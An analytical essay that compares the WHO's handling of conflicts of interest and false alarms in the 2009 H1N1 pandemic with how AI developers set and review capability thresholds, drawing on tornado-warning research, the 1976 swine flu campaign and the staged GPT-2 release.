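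The parliamentary inquiry began with a motion entitled "Faked pandemics", which the German politician and doctor Wolfgang Wodarg put to the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly in December 2009. Paul Flynn, the British MP who led the inquiry, was more cautious. In *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, Flynn (2010) treated direct influence by the drug industry as a possibility to investigate. He attributed the suspicion to the money at stake. The bank JP Morgan had estimated that manufacturers would make $7 billion to $10 billion in profit from the vaccines. Flynn also criticised companies for pressing governments to activate their advance contracts quickly. Poland did not buy a large stock of the vaccine. Its health minister objected to paying two or three times the price of seasonal vaccine and to accepting full responsibility for side effects.

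The WHO would not give Flynn the names of the Emergency Committee's members or their declarations of interest, so investigative journalists were the only source on the subject. On 24 June 2010, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe passed a resolution, *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, that called on health authorities to publish all experts' declarations and to exclude anyone with a conflict of interest from sensitive decisions.

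### What the Review Committee could rule out

Chan replied in a letter, "At no time, not for one second, did commercial interests enter my decision-making" (quoted in Mara, 2010, *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*).

The WHO's Review Committee largely agreed with her. In its interviews and the WHO's internal papers, it found "no evidence of attempted or actual influence by commercial interests". It also emailed the Emergency Committee's members. Eight of the 15 replied, along with one adviser, and none had noticed pressure from third parties. Some thought the WHO had declared Phase 6 too late, and none thought it had done so too early.

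The WHO delayed declaring Phase 6 for weeks, which is the best evidence against the charge that it rushed to benefit vaccine makers. If companies were secretly pushing for a declaration, they did not get one during that time.

But the timing has no bearing on the 1999 and 2004 guidance, for which Cohen and Carter had their best evidence. Interviews and internal papers might reveal that a company pressured an official, but they are much less likely to reveal that it found experts who already favoured its product and helped them to be heard. Roche's marketing plan for oseltamivir, which Cohen and Carter quote, aimed to "align Roche with credible third party advocates". Such advocates may be sincere, and there would be no record of pressure because nobody had applied any, but governments would still hear more from the drug's supporters than from sceptics.

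The Review Committee thought critics had overlooked a simpler explanation, which was that public health officials are trained to prevent disease and would rather err on the side of safety. This probably explains much of what the WHO did in 2009. It doesn't rule out commercial influence, though, since a company that sells a preventive drug would naturally look for allies among people who think this way.

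Michael Osterholm, who directs the research centre that publishes CIDRAP News, defended the advisers. He said that only a small group of researchers had ever specialised in influenza antivirals, and that to exclude those who had worked with manufacturers "would be to exclude the universe of expertise". He saw no evidence that any of them had acted improperly, and Cohen and Carter had produced none. The accusation of a rush to Phase 6 therefore fails, but nobody has established whether experts without these ties would have given the same advice about stockpiles.

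Critics also doubted the Review Committee's independence. Cohen and Carter found that 13 of its 29 original members were on the roster of experts from which the Director-General picks Emergency Committees. One of them, John Mackenzie, chaired the Emergency Committee and would have been reviewing his own advice. Flynn was "very concerned" about this overlap.

An Associated Press reporter raised the matter with Fineberg in April 2010, at the end of the Review Committee's first meeting. According to WHO's *Transcript of press briefing at the Palais des Nations, Geneva* (2010), Fineberg distinguished a conflict of interest, a financial stake in the outcome, from bias, a prior inclination from experience. He thought a panel should generally exclude people with financial conflicts. He considered bias usual among people who knew the subject, so he thought the panel should disclose it and have members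 withdraw from discussions of their own work.

Mackenzie and Anthony Evans, another member of the Emergency Committee, resigned from the panel before it finished and gave evidence to it as witnesses. The Emergency Committee's advice was central to the whole review, so withdrawing from parts of it would hardly have been enough for Mackenzie. Other panel members had less obvious reasons to be lenient. Arlene King had led the pandemic response in Ontario and Mahmudur Rahman in Bangladesh, so a finding that the world had overreacted would have reflected badly on them too.

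Still, the panel held its plenary meetings in front of journalists and heard from Flynn, the BMJ's editor and Tom Jefferson, a Cochrane researcher who had criticised the response. It also upheld many of the complaints about secrecy and poor management of conflicts, so it was probably not trying only to protect the WHO.

### The names that the WHO withheld

Until August 2010, the WHO had named only one member of the Emergency Committee, Mackenzie. It published the other names on 10 August, the day Chan declared the pandemic over. The WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee* lists interests that five members and one adviser had declared.

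Monto had the most extensive ties. He had consulted for five manufacturers, for less than $10,000 each, and his research unit had received a grant from Sanofi Pasteur. Neil Ferguson, the epidemic modeller who advised the committee, had consulted for three companies until 2007 and earned less than $7,000 from them that year. The money linked to Nancy Cox, John Wood and Maria Zambon went to their laboratories or institutions. Claude Thibeault was medical adviser to the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines. Nobody had accused the committee of favouring airlines, although it repeatedly advised against travel restrictions.

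The WHO had told the committee's members about one another's interests and decided none of them justified excluding anyone. If it had published the list in April 2009, it would probably have faced only some awkward questions. By August 2010 it had been refusing to publish for months, and the list looked like an admission of wrongdoing. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *WHO swine flu advisors declare links to drug companies* (2010) reported that "a further four experts" had received money from the industry.

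The WHO's secrecy was meant to protect its advisers from outside influence. Mackenzie had advised it during SARS and remembered pressure from drug companies, makers of diagnostic tests and worried governments, so he thought anonymity was "absolutely essential". *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Pandemic Flu Response* (Mara, 2010) reports his argument that only he could have been approached in 2009, because only his name was public. He said nobody from the industry had approached him.

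Anonymity probably hid the committee's members from the public better than from the industry. Cohen and Carter found that only about 15 of the roughly 160 people on the roster were influenza experts, and they identified three members of the committee. A manufacturer that had worked with the same scientists for years could presumably have identified at least as many.

The secrecy also harmed people it was not meant to affect. Committee members had signed confidentiality agreements, so they could not answer accusations against them. Some journalists assumed that the decisions came from the Strategic Advisory Group of Experts on Immunization, a separate WHO vaccine advisory panel, and its members received personal abuse. The WHO published the names of that panel's members and summaries of their interests, which made it hard to argue that experts could not work in public.

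Of the nine Emergency Committee members who answered the Review Committee's email, five wanted the WHO to publish names and four did not. Ferguson would have been "perfectly happy" for the WHO to name him, according to a summary by the health policy organisation KFF. The Review Committee accepted that the discussions should stay private so that advisers could speak frankly, but concluded that the WHO should have named the advisers from the start. The WHO usually revealed names after a consultation, which often lasted a single day, but the Emergency Committee served for more than 15 months. Changing the policy halfway through would have looked like giving in to critics.

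The Review Committee recommended that the WHO publish experts' names and relevant relationships when it proposes to appoint them, and let the public comment during a probationary period. The committee also asked for clear standards on when a conflict disqualifies someone, and for an ethics officer. In 2013, the WHO named the members of its next Emergency Committee, on MERS, while that committee was still working. The IHR amendments in force since September 2025 require the Director-General to inform states of an Emergency Committee's composition as well as its views.

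### Why a developer might avoid declaring a threshold met

In 2009 critics feared that people who would profit from a pandemic declaration had helped to bring it about. An AI developer has the opposite conflict of interest. It writes the capability threshold, runs most of the tests and may lose money if it concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, so it has an incentive to avoid that conclusion even when the evidence supports it.

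Disclosure, the main demand of 2010, does little to address an AI company's conflict of interest, because everybody already knows that the company makes money by selling AI. Withdrawal doesn't work either, because a whole company cannot withdraw from a decision about its own model the way Monto could have left a discussion about vaccines.

A wrongly withheld alarm is also harder to notice than a false one. By the autumn of 2009, it was publicly clear that H1N1 was killing fewer people than governments had feared. If a developer wrongly decides that its model cannot help someone make a weapon, outsiders may learn of the mistake only when an employee speaks up or somebody uses the model to do harm.

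Companies have not always followed this incentive. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both applied stronger safeguards without proof that their models had crossed a threshold. But they could keep selling the models with those safeguards in place, which they could not have done under a pause.

Some critics of the industry think developers gain from alarm. This idea underlies David Sacks's charge that Amodei's proposed legislation amounts to "regulatory capture". A large developer can afford evaluators, security specialists and lawyers, while a new competitor may not be able to. A company that publishes its model weights might be unable to comply with some rules. Warnings can also be good advertising. When Anthropic said in a securities filing that it expected AI to double the pace of progress, it disclosed a danger but also told investors that its technology was extremely powerful.

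ESWI, an influenza group funded by drug companies, is a precedent. It urged governments to stockpile the companies' products. But a warning can be true even if someone profits from it. Vaccine makers profited from the 2009 pandemic, and the virus was real. Lawmakers can also write rules that limit the burden on newcomers. Anthropic's own policy recommends avoiding unnecessary burdens on smaller developers, and the heaviest duties in California's SB 53 apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

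The same company can have incentives both to warn of danger and to play it down. A general warning about AI may bring it attention and favourable laws, while a finding that its newest model is too dangerous to sell will cost it money. A company's warning therefore deserves more trust when the company loses something by giving it.

Outside evaluators have interests as well. Flynn opens his explanatory memorandum with a remark by Philip Alcabes, a professor who has written about epidemics, that influenza researchers must persuade funders of "the urgency of fighting a coming plague". A non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI could be suspected of exaggerating them for the same reason. An evaluator that depends on contracts from developers has an incentive to understate risks, because it could lose the next contract if it reports an unwelcome finding.

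### How Anthropic chooses outside reviewers

Anthropic's policy of July 2026 addresses some of this by restricting who can serve as an outside reviewer of its Risk Reports. Reviewers must have experience in testing for dangerous capabilities. They should also have reasons to be candid, which rules out teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the work and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and none of these people may be a relative, partner or housemate of anyone at the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

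These rules are stricter than the ones the WHO applied in 2009, but they don't define "financial interest", which matters in a small field. Shares would clearly count, but a past consultancy fee of a few thousand dollars may or may not, and that was the kind of tie that caused the WHO so much trouble. The policy also doesn't require reviewers to publish any lesser ties.

Reviewers get good access once they are appointed. Anthropic may withhold only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. It asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days, including their view of what it has removed from the public version. They must not disclose confidential information but may otherwise criticise the report and the company's conduct during the review.

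A review becomes compulsory only after Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for AI research, so a company that wrongly decided its model was below the threshold would not have to let a reviewer check that decision. The trust can ask for a review at any time, which helps if its members suspect a problem.

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but the announcement concerned expected progress rather than a particular model. The duty to arrange a review depends on a model crossing the threshold, so it is unclear whether the announcement triggered that duty.

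A required review can also come too late to affect the decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board and the trust, and the reviewer may receive it up to a week after that. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report.

Employees may be a better check on under-declaring, because they can see the evidence earlier. Anthropic promises to give at least 200 of them the full Risk Report. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and to someone other than the officer responsible for the policy. The company promises not to retaliate, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. An outside firm is to check once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions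 were right.

### What the laws require

The company can rewrite the policy that contains all these promises, but California's SB 53 makes some protections binding. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, to disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess its catastrophic risks. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply with the disclosure rule by saying so. The law also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about those risks. It protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

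New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a framework. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. Both laws would help the public learn about failures, but both leave the judgment about a threshold to the developer.

The EU code of practice goes further on independence. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified outside evaluators test models that may pose systemic risks. They are exempt if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they cannot find a suitable evaluator. Signatories also send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model and promise not to retaliate against staff who take concerns to the office.

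| Complaint about the WHO | Closest AI rule | Would it have met the complaint? |
|---|---|---|
| It kept its advisers' names secret | Anthropic asks outside reviewers to publish their findings | Largely |
| It did not publish their ties to industry | Anthropic excludes reviewers with a financial interest, but does not promise to publish lesser ties | Partly |
| People with industry ties wrote its guidance | None; developers write their own thresholds | No |
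| Its advisers could not answer accusations | SB 53, the EU code and Anthropic's policy protect staff who raise safety concerns | Only if the accusation concerned safety |
| Its reviewers were too close to it | Anthropic's rules on reviewers; independent evaluators under the EU code | Partly |

The most serious gap is the lack of a rule on who writes the threshold, because a strict test against a badly chosen threshold achieves little. A public fund for independent research and expert advice, which the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe proposed in 2010, would help to fill this gap. Drug companies might have been obliged to pay for it. If AI developers paid into such a fund and a public body chose the evaluators, evaluators would not risk their income by reporting bad news. They would still need a legal right to examine the models.

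Barbara Mintzes, a researcher on drug promotion whom Cohen and Carter interviewed, made the other suggestion: the WHO should consult experts with industry ties but keep them off decision-making committees. In AI, a developer's engineers could explain how a model works and what the tests measure, while people the developer does not pay set the threshold and judge the results.

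## What false alarms cost, and how credibility survives them

Fewer people would have asked who paid the WHO's advisers if H1N1 had killed as many people as governments feared. But raising an alarm can be the right decision even if the danger never arrives, and a short calculation shows how often to expect a justified alarm to turn out false.

Suppose an official thinks that a disaster has probability p. If she raises the alarm and nothing happens, people bear the cost of a false alarm, C_false. If she stays silent and the disaster comes, they bear the cost of a miss, C_miss, which is the harm that a warning would have prevented, less the cost of responding. The expected cost of a needless alarm is (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of silence is p × C_miss. She should raise the alarm when

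p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, raising the alarm is worthwhile once the probability of a real threat reaches 1/51, or about 2%. An official who raises the alarm at exactly that probability will be wrong 50 times out of 51 on average. Even after 30 such alarms, it is more likely than not that all of them were false.

The probability of danger that justifies an alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. Screening users' questions about biology costs an AI developer far less than halting a training run, so it makes sense at a much lower probability. That probability also depends on whose losses the decision-maker counts. Suppose a company bears all the losses from a false alarm but only a tenth of the losses from a miss, because most of the victims would be other people. Its own cut-off is then about 17%, when the right cut-off for society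 is 2%.

### When people stop listening

Aesop's shepherd boy faced the same choice. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) assume that answering an alarm costs $60, for an hour's work by six villagers, and that ignoring a real wolf costs $600, for three lost sheep. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10% likely. As many as nine in ten of his alarms could then be false, but the villagers stopped believing him after two or three false alarms.

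If a fixed share of the villagers always ignored him, his cut-off would stay the same, because the harm from a false alarm and the benefit of a true one would shrink in the same proportion. It changes only if each false alarm makes the villagers less likely to heed the next one. A false alarm then also causes harm later, when they ignore a true warning.

Suppose a false alarm directly causes 1 unit of harm and a miss causes 50. If the false alarm leads 10% of people to ignore the next real alarm, it adds 10% of 50, or 5 units, to the direct harm.

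| Fall in the share of people who heed the next real alarm | Full cost of a false alarm | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2% |
| 2 percentage points | 2 | 4% |
| 10 percentage points | 6 | 11% |
| 20 percentage points | 11 | 18% |

Even a small loss of trust doubles the cut-off, but the table's figures apply only if a real disaster comes before trust recovers. If the chance of that were one in five, a 10-point fall in trust would add only 1 to the cost, and the cut-off would be 4%.

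Roulston and Smith built a fuller model, in which people comply more when forecasters raise the cut-off, the lowest probability at which they issue a warning. In its simplest version, forecasts of every probability are equally common and the share of people who comply equals the cut-off. If responding costs very little compared with the possible loss, the best cut-off is 1/√3, or about 58%. The UK Met Office was using a similar cut-off, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather. If people are more tolerant of false alarms and responding costs 1% of the loss, the best cut-off is about 30%, which cuts expected costs by more than half compared with a cut-off of 1%.

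But raising the cut-off helps much less when the danger is rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms. In the model, it then saves less than 5%, because people act only on near-certain warnings, which are very rare. Pandemics and AI catastrophes are closer to this case than to ordinary bad weather. An official who waited for near-certainty would usually keep the public happy but seldom protect it, so it matters a lot whether false alarms really make people stop listening.

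### The evidence from tornado warnings

Much of the evidence on false alarms comes from US tornado warnings. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) notes that about three-quarters of these warnings are false alarms, and that the share varies by place.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used this variation to study tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. An area's false-alarm ratio is the share of its warnings that no tornado followed. In their regression, a one-standard-deviation increase in this ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The association held whichever area or period they used to calculate the ratio. They estimated that a fall in the national ratio over those years had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

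This is the best evidence that false alarms lead to deaths. But the study counted casualties and did not observe how people responded to warnings, so some other difference between regions could explain part of the result.

Trainor et al. (2015) surveyed 804 residents of counties with recent tornado warnings about what they had done in response. Each additional percentage point in a county's false-alarm ratio was associated with about 2% lower odds of taking any protective action, which compounds to about 18% lower odds for a ten-point difference. Yet nearly 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at only 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, when the true ratio in most areas was above 50%. This misjudgment makes the link hard to explain, unless people learned from experience without keeping count. Trainor et al. urged "significant caution" in interpreting it.

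Lim and colleagues did not find that false alarms made people less likely to act on warnings. In 2016 they ran four online surveys with 4,162 participants in 12 southeastern US states and matched the answers to county records. On average, about 87% of a county's warnings were false alarms, while participants guessed 39%. The actual percentage did not predict whether people had acted on a warning. Those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because people who take warnings seriously notice more false alarms. After a false alarm, people mostly reported relief and gratitude, and 58% expected to listen more closely next time, although 44% expected to be more critical.

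A survey of 997 residents of Kyushu in Japan, *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, also found no relation between the actual false alarm ratio and people's impression of it. In this survey, though, people who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate. The effect was weaker among those who felt pleased or at ease after a false alarm.

Surveys cannot easily separate cause from effect, so LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) ran an experiment, reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. In it, 354 students played the role of a road maintenance company that could pay $1,000 to salt the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the roads froze (PR Newswire, *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, 2015). The advice to salt was wrong 29 times out of 45 (64%) for one group and 38 times out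 of 56 (68%) for another. The second group followed the advice less often and made worse decisions. Slightly lowering the share of false alarms made no significant difference, and a very low share also led to worse decisions.

A single false alarm seems to do little damage. On 26 October 2024, Israel's earthquake warning system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people. *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert* (Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner, 2026) surveyed 1,043 people, only some of whom had received the alert. Most remained willing to follow future warnings, although they were less tolerant of false earthquake alerts than of false missile alerts. Israelis had lived with missile alerts almost daily for a year, so their tolerance may not be typical.

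Together, the studies suggest that frequent false alarms probably reduce people's response, but much less than the fable implies. Reducing false alarms also has drawbacks. Lim and colleagues report that since 2012 the US has had a lower false-alarm ratio but has also detected a smaller share of tornadoes and given less notice of them. They also cite Ripberger and colleagues' finding that missed tornadoes, like false alarms, lowered trust in the weather service.

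These findings carry over only partly to pandemics and AI. A household that shelters for half an hour loses very little and gets another warning within a year or two. A health minister who buys 94 million doses of vaccine spends hundreds of millions of euros and may lose office over it. An AI company or government that acts on a capability threshold is more like the minister.

### The American swine flu campaign of 1976

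The United States had already been through an expensive false alarm over influenza. In early 1976 a swine influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. David Sencer, the director of the CDC, feared a repeat of 1918 and recommended vaccinating the whole country. President Gerald Ford announced the campaign in March. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, and the disease never reappeared. The next health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked the political scientist Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg for an account of the episode, which became *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978). Fineberg chaired the WHO's Review Committee three decades later.

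One of Sencer's scientific advisers, Reuel Stallones, explained how the experts had reasoned. There were four possible outcomes, depending on whether a pandemic came and whether there was a vaccination campaign. In his view, only a pandemic without a campaign did avoidable harm. This amounts to assuming that a false alarm does no harm, which puts the cut-off probability at zero, so any possibility of a pandemic justifies vaccinating everyone.

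Ford also lacked a numerical estimate of the chance of a pandemic, which Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, refused on principle to give. He heard that there was a "strong possibility" and that its probability was unknown. By July there had been no new cases anywhere for months, but a pandemic was still possible, and he had never learned what evidence would justify stopping. *Reflections*, the book's chapter of lessons, concludes that anyone in his position would have been stuck.

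The costs appeared soon after vaccination began on 1 October. On 11 October, three people over 70 with heart conditions died in Pittsburgh shortly after being vaccinated at the same clinic. Within about a day, nine states suspended vaccination, and news agencies began counting deaths across the country. Donald Millar of the CDC then explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 die on any given day, so some were bound to die soon after being vaccinated. According to *The Swine Flu Affair*, officials had foreseen such coincidences but had not prepared the public for them, partly because they feared that fewer people would get vaccinated.

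In August, 53% of Americans intended to get the vaccine, and that share drifted down from mid-October. The number vaccinated each week still rose from 2.4 million during the Pittsburgh scare to 6.4 million in mid-November, as more states started their clinics, and then fell to 2.3 million in mid-December. The government suspended the campaign that month after doctors linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal form of paralysis. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk at about one death in two million vaccinations, which implies around 20 deaths.

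The vaccine would have carried the same risk in a severe pandemic, but few people would then have objected to 20 deaths in protecting 40 million. The response caused cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, and this harm looked so bad because there was no pandemic to weigh it against. A false alarm that sends people to a cellar for half an hour damages trust much less.

*Reflections* predicts that people would accuse the CDC of crying "wolf" over later proposals in preventive medicine, and quotes a television reporter who thought the agency had "lost its innocence". Neither the prediction nor the quote measures trust, but one consequence followed within weeks. Officials had withheld stocks of influenza vaccine after the side effect was discovered, and Califano recalls in his introduction to Neustadt and Fineberg's book that he had to decide in February 1977 whether to release them. Officials remembered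 the episode for years, and Fukuda was still citing it in 2009.

### Trust and vaccination after 2009

The clearest signs of damage after 2009 come from France. In its national health survey, the share of adults with an unfavourable view of vaccination rose from about 10% in 2005 to 38% in 2010, though many of them objected only to particular vaccines, above all the one against H1N1. The following winter, uptake of the seasonal influenza vaccine fell from about 60% to about 52% in the groups that French authorities target, mainly older people and those with chronic illnesses, and it kept falling for several years.

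Narcolepsy, a disorder that causes sudden and uncontrollable sleepiness, may not fully explain this. Researchers linked the disorder to Pandemrix, GSK's H1N1 vaccine, mostly in children and teenagers. In Finland, vaccinated people aged 4 to 19 were roughly 13 times as likely to develop it as unvaccinated people the same age, or about one extra case for every 16,000 vaccinated.

But Sweden and Finland reported the first suspicious cases of narcolepsy in August 2010, after the French survey had finished. Narcolepsy therefore cannot explain the earlier change in French opinion, although it may have contributed to the later fall in uptake.

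The remaining explanations are the WHO's alert, the French campaign and the mildness of the disease, and the survey cannot separate their effects. Other countries received the same alert, but opinion turned unusually sharply in France. This suggests causes specific to France, such as the size of its vaccine order, the half-empty vaccination centres and the months of argument over the cost. The WHO's declaration gave the government a reason to launch its campaign, but people probably judged the campaign by how the government ran it.

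The harm from Pandemrix did not always turn people against other vaccines. Sweden vaccinated about 60% of its population against H1N1 and had many cases of narcolepsy, yet uptake of the main childhood vaccines stayed around 97%. Parents apparently distinguished a new vaccine made in a hurry from those they had known for decades.

### Whether the criticism made officials slower

The Nation's *How Prepared Are We for the Next Great Flu Breakout?* (2010) warned that attacks on the WHO would make it less cautious and the world more dangerous. In *The Legacy of the Pandemic Preparedness Regime*, Bourrier and Deml (2022) argue that criticism of the 2009 response, together with fatigue and budget cuts after 2008, explains why countries were poorly prepared for COVID-19 in 2020.

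Their article is a literature review and does not measure how much each cause contributed. But some of its own details indicate that governments apparently kept writing pandemic plans, whatever they had concluded about the WHO. Britain, Germany, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland all updated their plans after 2009. Britain also ran several exercises between 2016 and 2018, which revealed gaps in its preparations. A 2019 index ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries in the world, and both then had some of the worst excess mortality from COVID-19.

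There is a stronger case that the criticism after H1N1 affected what governments bought. The French state held roughly a billion surgical masks after 2009 and about 117 million by early 2020. The politicians and officials who ran down the stock had seen Roselyne Bachelot, the health minister in 2009, publicly criticised for buying too much. There were other causes too. The government had made employers responsible for their own supplies, and checks in 2018 found most of the remaining masks unfit for use, so nobody can say how many masks France would have kept if H1N1 had been severe.

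If criticism over the 2009 pandemic made the WHO more hesitant to declare emergencies, the effect was neither lasting nor consistent. The WHO was slow to act on Ebola in 2014, but the memory of 2009 was at most an unstated reason. It declared an emergency over Zika in 2016 while admitting large gaps in knowledge, and in May 2026 Tedros declared one without waiting for his committee.

### GPT-2, the first well-known false alarm in AI

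In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

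Critics called OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model a publicity stunt and complained that it kept academics from studying the model. Headlines described GPT-2 as "too dangerous to release", though OpenAI had presented the decision more mildly, as an experiment in responsible publication. That August, two recent Brown University graduates released their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

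GPT-2 was a false alarm, since very little harm followed. OpenAI correctly predicted the kind of harm language models would cause but expected it too soon. Spammers and propagandists now use language models routinely, but those models are far more capable than GPT-2.

The decision is easier to defend under the expected-cost rule than its reputation suggests. The nine-month delay set researchers back somewhat and was fully reversible, so even a small chance of serious misuse could have justified it. The stronger objection is that a warning is only as valuable as the harm it prevents, and this delay could not have prevented much. If two graduates could reproduce the model within six months, a well-funded propagandist could have done so too.

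OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2 has made later warnings less credible. Sceptics still bring it up when a developer calls a new model dangerous, often without mentioning that OpenAI had released the full model by the end of that year. Because OpenAI described the danger in general terms, nobody could say afterwards which prediction had failed, and people remembered the headline.

### How people received the precautionary safeguards

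When Anthropic and OpenAI activated stronger safeguards in 2025 and 2026, they chose their words more carefully, calling the step precautionary. They also put the models on sale the same day, so most customers lost nothing.

The people who did lose something had legitimate questions about biology or chemistry that the classifiers blocked by mistake. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had halved such errors since Claude Opus 4 launched in May, and cut them to a tenth of the level it had first reported. These errors are an ordinary product complaint, and they become less common as the classifiers improve.

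Anthropic acknowledged that governments were harder to impress, and some officials were openly hostile to its warnings. In October 2025 David Sacks accused the company of a strategy based on "fear-mongering", although he was responding to an essay by one of its founders, not to the safeguards. There seems to be no research like the tornado studies on whether people take such announcements less seriously as they accumulate. The more likely problem for now is that few people outside the field notice them, because they don't require anyone else to do anything.

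### Why a working safeguard looks like a false alarm

When a developer's safeguards work, they prevent the event that would have shown they were needed. Suppose Claude Opus 4 could have helped a novice make a biological weapon, and Anthropic's safeguards stopped everyone who tried. The public would have seen no attack, just as it would have if the model could not have helped anybody. A weather forecaster, by contrast, can check whether a tornado came.

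Timing sometimes shows whether a precaution stopped a threat. In 1976 the swine influenza virus had disappeared months before the first vaccination, so nobody could credit the campaign with stopping it. With AI, other companies' models can provide a rough comparison. If an equally capable model is widely available without safeguards and nobody misuses it, the precaution probably wasn't needed. This test is slow, though, because very few people try to make such weapons, and if the danger is real, the test reveals it only through actual harm.

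A developer could also publish how many dangerous requests it has blocked. That number alone is weak evidence of a real threat, since most people who ask an alarming question are curious or testing the safeguards, and a stricter classifier blocks more requests. A few well-documented cases of people who had materials and a plan would be more convincing, though the developer might have to leave the details to the police.

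AI has one advantage over influenza and tornadoes because a model stays the same. A developer can keep the weights of a model it released under precautionary safeguards and test it again years later, with better methods and without the safeguards. If the developer finds that the model could never have helped a novice, it can say so, and if the model could have helped, the precaution looks much better than it did at the time. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has promised to determine whether each such model could have helped a novice and publish the answer.

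### What protects credibility

Giving people a probability has the best experimental support. In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, adding the chance of freezing to the forecast improved compliance and decisions more than reducing false alarms did. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, a study of advice in a similar game of costs and losses, found that a flat recommendation to act is more prone to the cry-wolf effect because it sounds more certain than it is. Combining the recommendation with a probability kept most of the benefits of both. Explaining how probabilities lead to recommendations, without giving the figures, showed little sign of working as a substitute.

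The probabilities in these experiments were reliable because they came from weather records or the rules of a game. Nobody has comparable records for engineered pandemics or runaway AI research. An honest estimate would be a wide range, and the public might still treat it as a prediction that the event will happen. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* satirizes this mistake. The boy warns of a 5% chance of a wolf, and when none comes the villagers call him an alarmist. Even if his estimates were accurate, ten such warnings would all pass without a wolf about 60% of the time, so the villagers would need far more than ten to judge his accuracy.

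When experts will not give a number, *Reflections* recommends asking which evidence, and when, would make officials change course, and what they would change to. Russell Alexander, one of the government's advisers, had raised this question in 1976. It suits AI well because a developer that cannot estimate the chance that its model would help a novice make a weapon can still say that it will drop a safeguard if a particular trial shows no benefit to novices, or tighten it if the benefit exceeds a stated size. Outsiders can then check, without waiting for a disaster, whether the developer did what it said.

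Calling an alert precautionary is easier, and it is honest if the alert really is a precaution. People seem to care whether an alarm was reasonable. When Trainor et al. asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a prediction that did not come true and 35% described an alarm that nobody had good reason to raise. But if a company uses the word "precautionary" for every model and never reports what it learned later, the word will eventually no longer help people judge how worried the company is.

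Early stages that require little probably help more, because they directly reduce the harm a false alarm does. *Reflections* suggests the government could have made the swine influenza vaccine in 1976 and held back mass vaccination until a second outbreak of a stated size. Sceptical state officials claimed they could have planned a campaign and vaccinated people within two months of the virus's return. Under this plan, the government would have ended up with unused vaccine and no cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome from it. But two months could be too long for a fast-moving virus, so the early stage has to include whatever takes longest to prepare. For an AI developer, that is probably security against theft of the model weights, which takes much longer to build than a classifier.

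Declaring an early stage causes little disruption only if other people treat it as early. Chan told the WHO's Review Committee that the phases were supposed to raise preparedness gradually without alarming the public, and that the opposite had happened. By 2009, governments had tied contracts and plans to the higher phases. AI companies should expect something similar if investors, insurers or regulators attach consequences to the companies' thresholds.

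Explaining a false alarm afterwards also seems to help. In *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a University College London briefing note, Mackie (2023) advises that people who understand why an alarm was false will usually respond as well to the next one. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion about hazard warnings in general. Mackie, however, distinguishes a single false alarm from repeated ones and notes that warnings become less effective over time if a high proportion of them are false. The New Zealand article also stresses people's trust in the issuing institution.

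An explanation works best when it comes early and admits any mistakes. The WHO answered its critics late and misstated how long the disputed sentence had been on its website, which made its sound arguments about the phases harder to believe. If it had admitted in July 2009 that its old description of a pandemic was wrong, the embarrassment would have lasted about a week.

AI companies have a further reason to hesitate, because admitting that a safeguard was unnecessary might annoy customers, and admitting that one was missing might bring a lawsuit. Anthropic set a small but useful precedent in 2024 when it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late. The disclosure did the company little harm and gave outsiders some reason to believe its later reports that it had kept to its policy.
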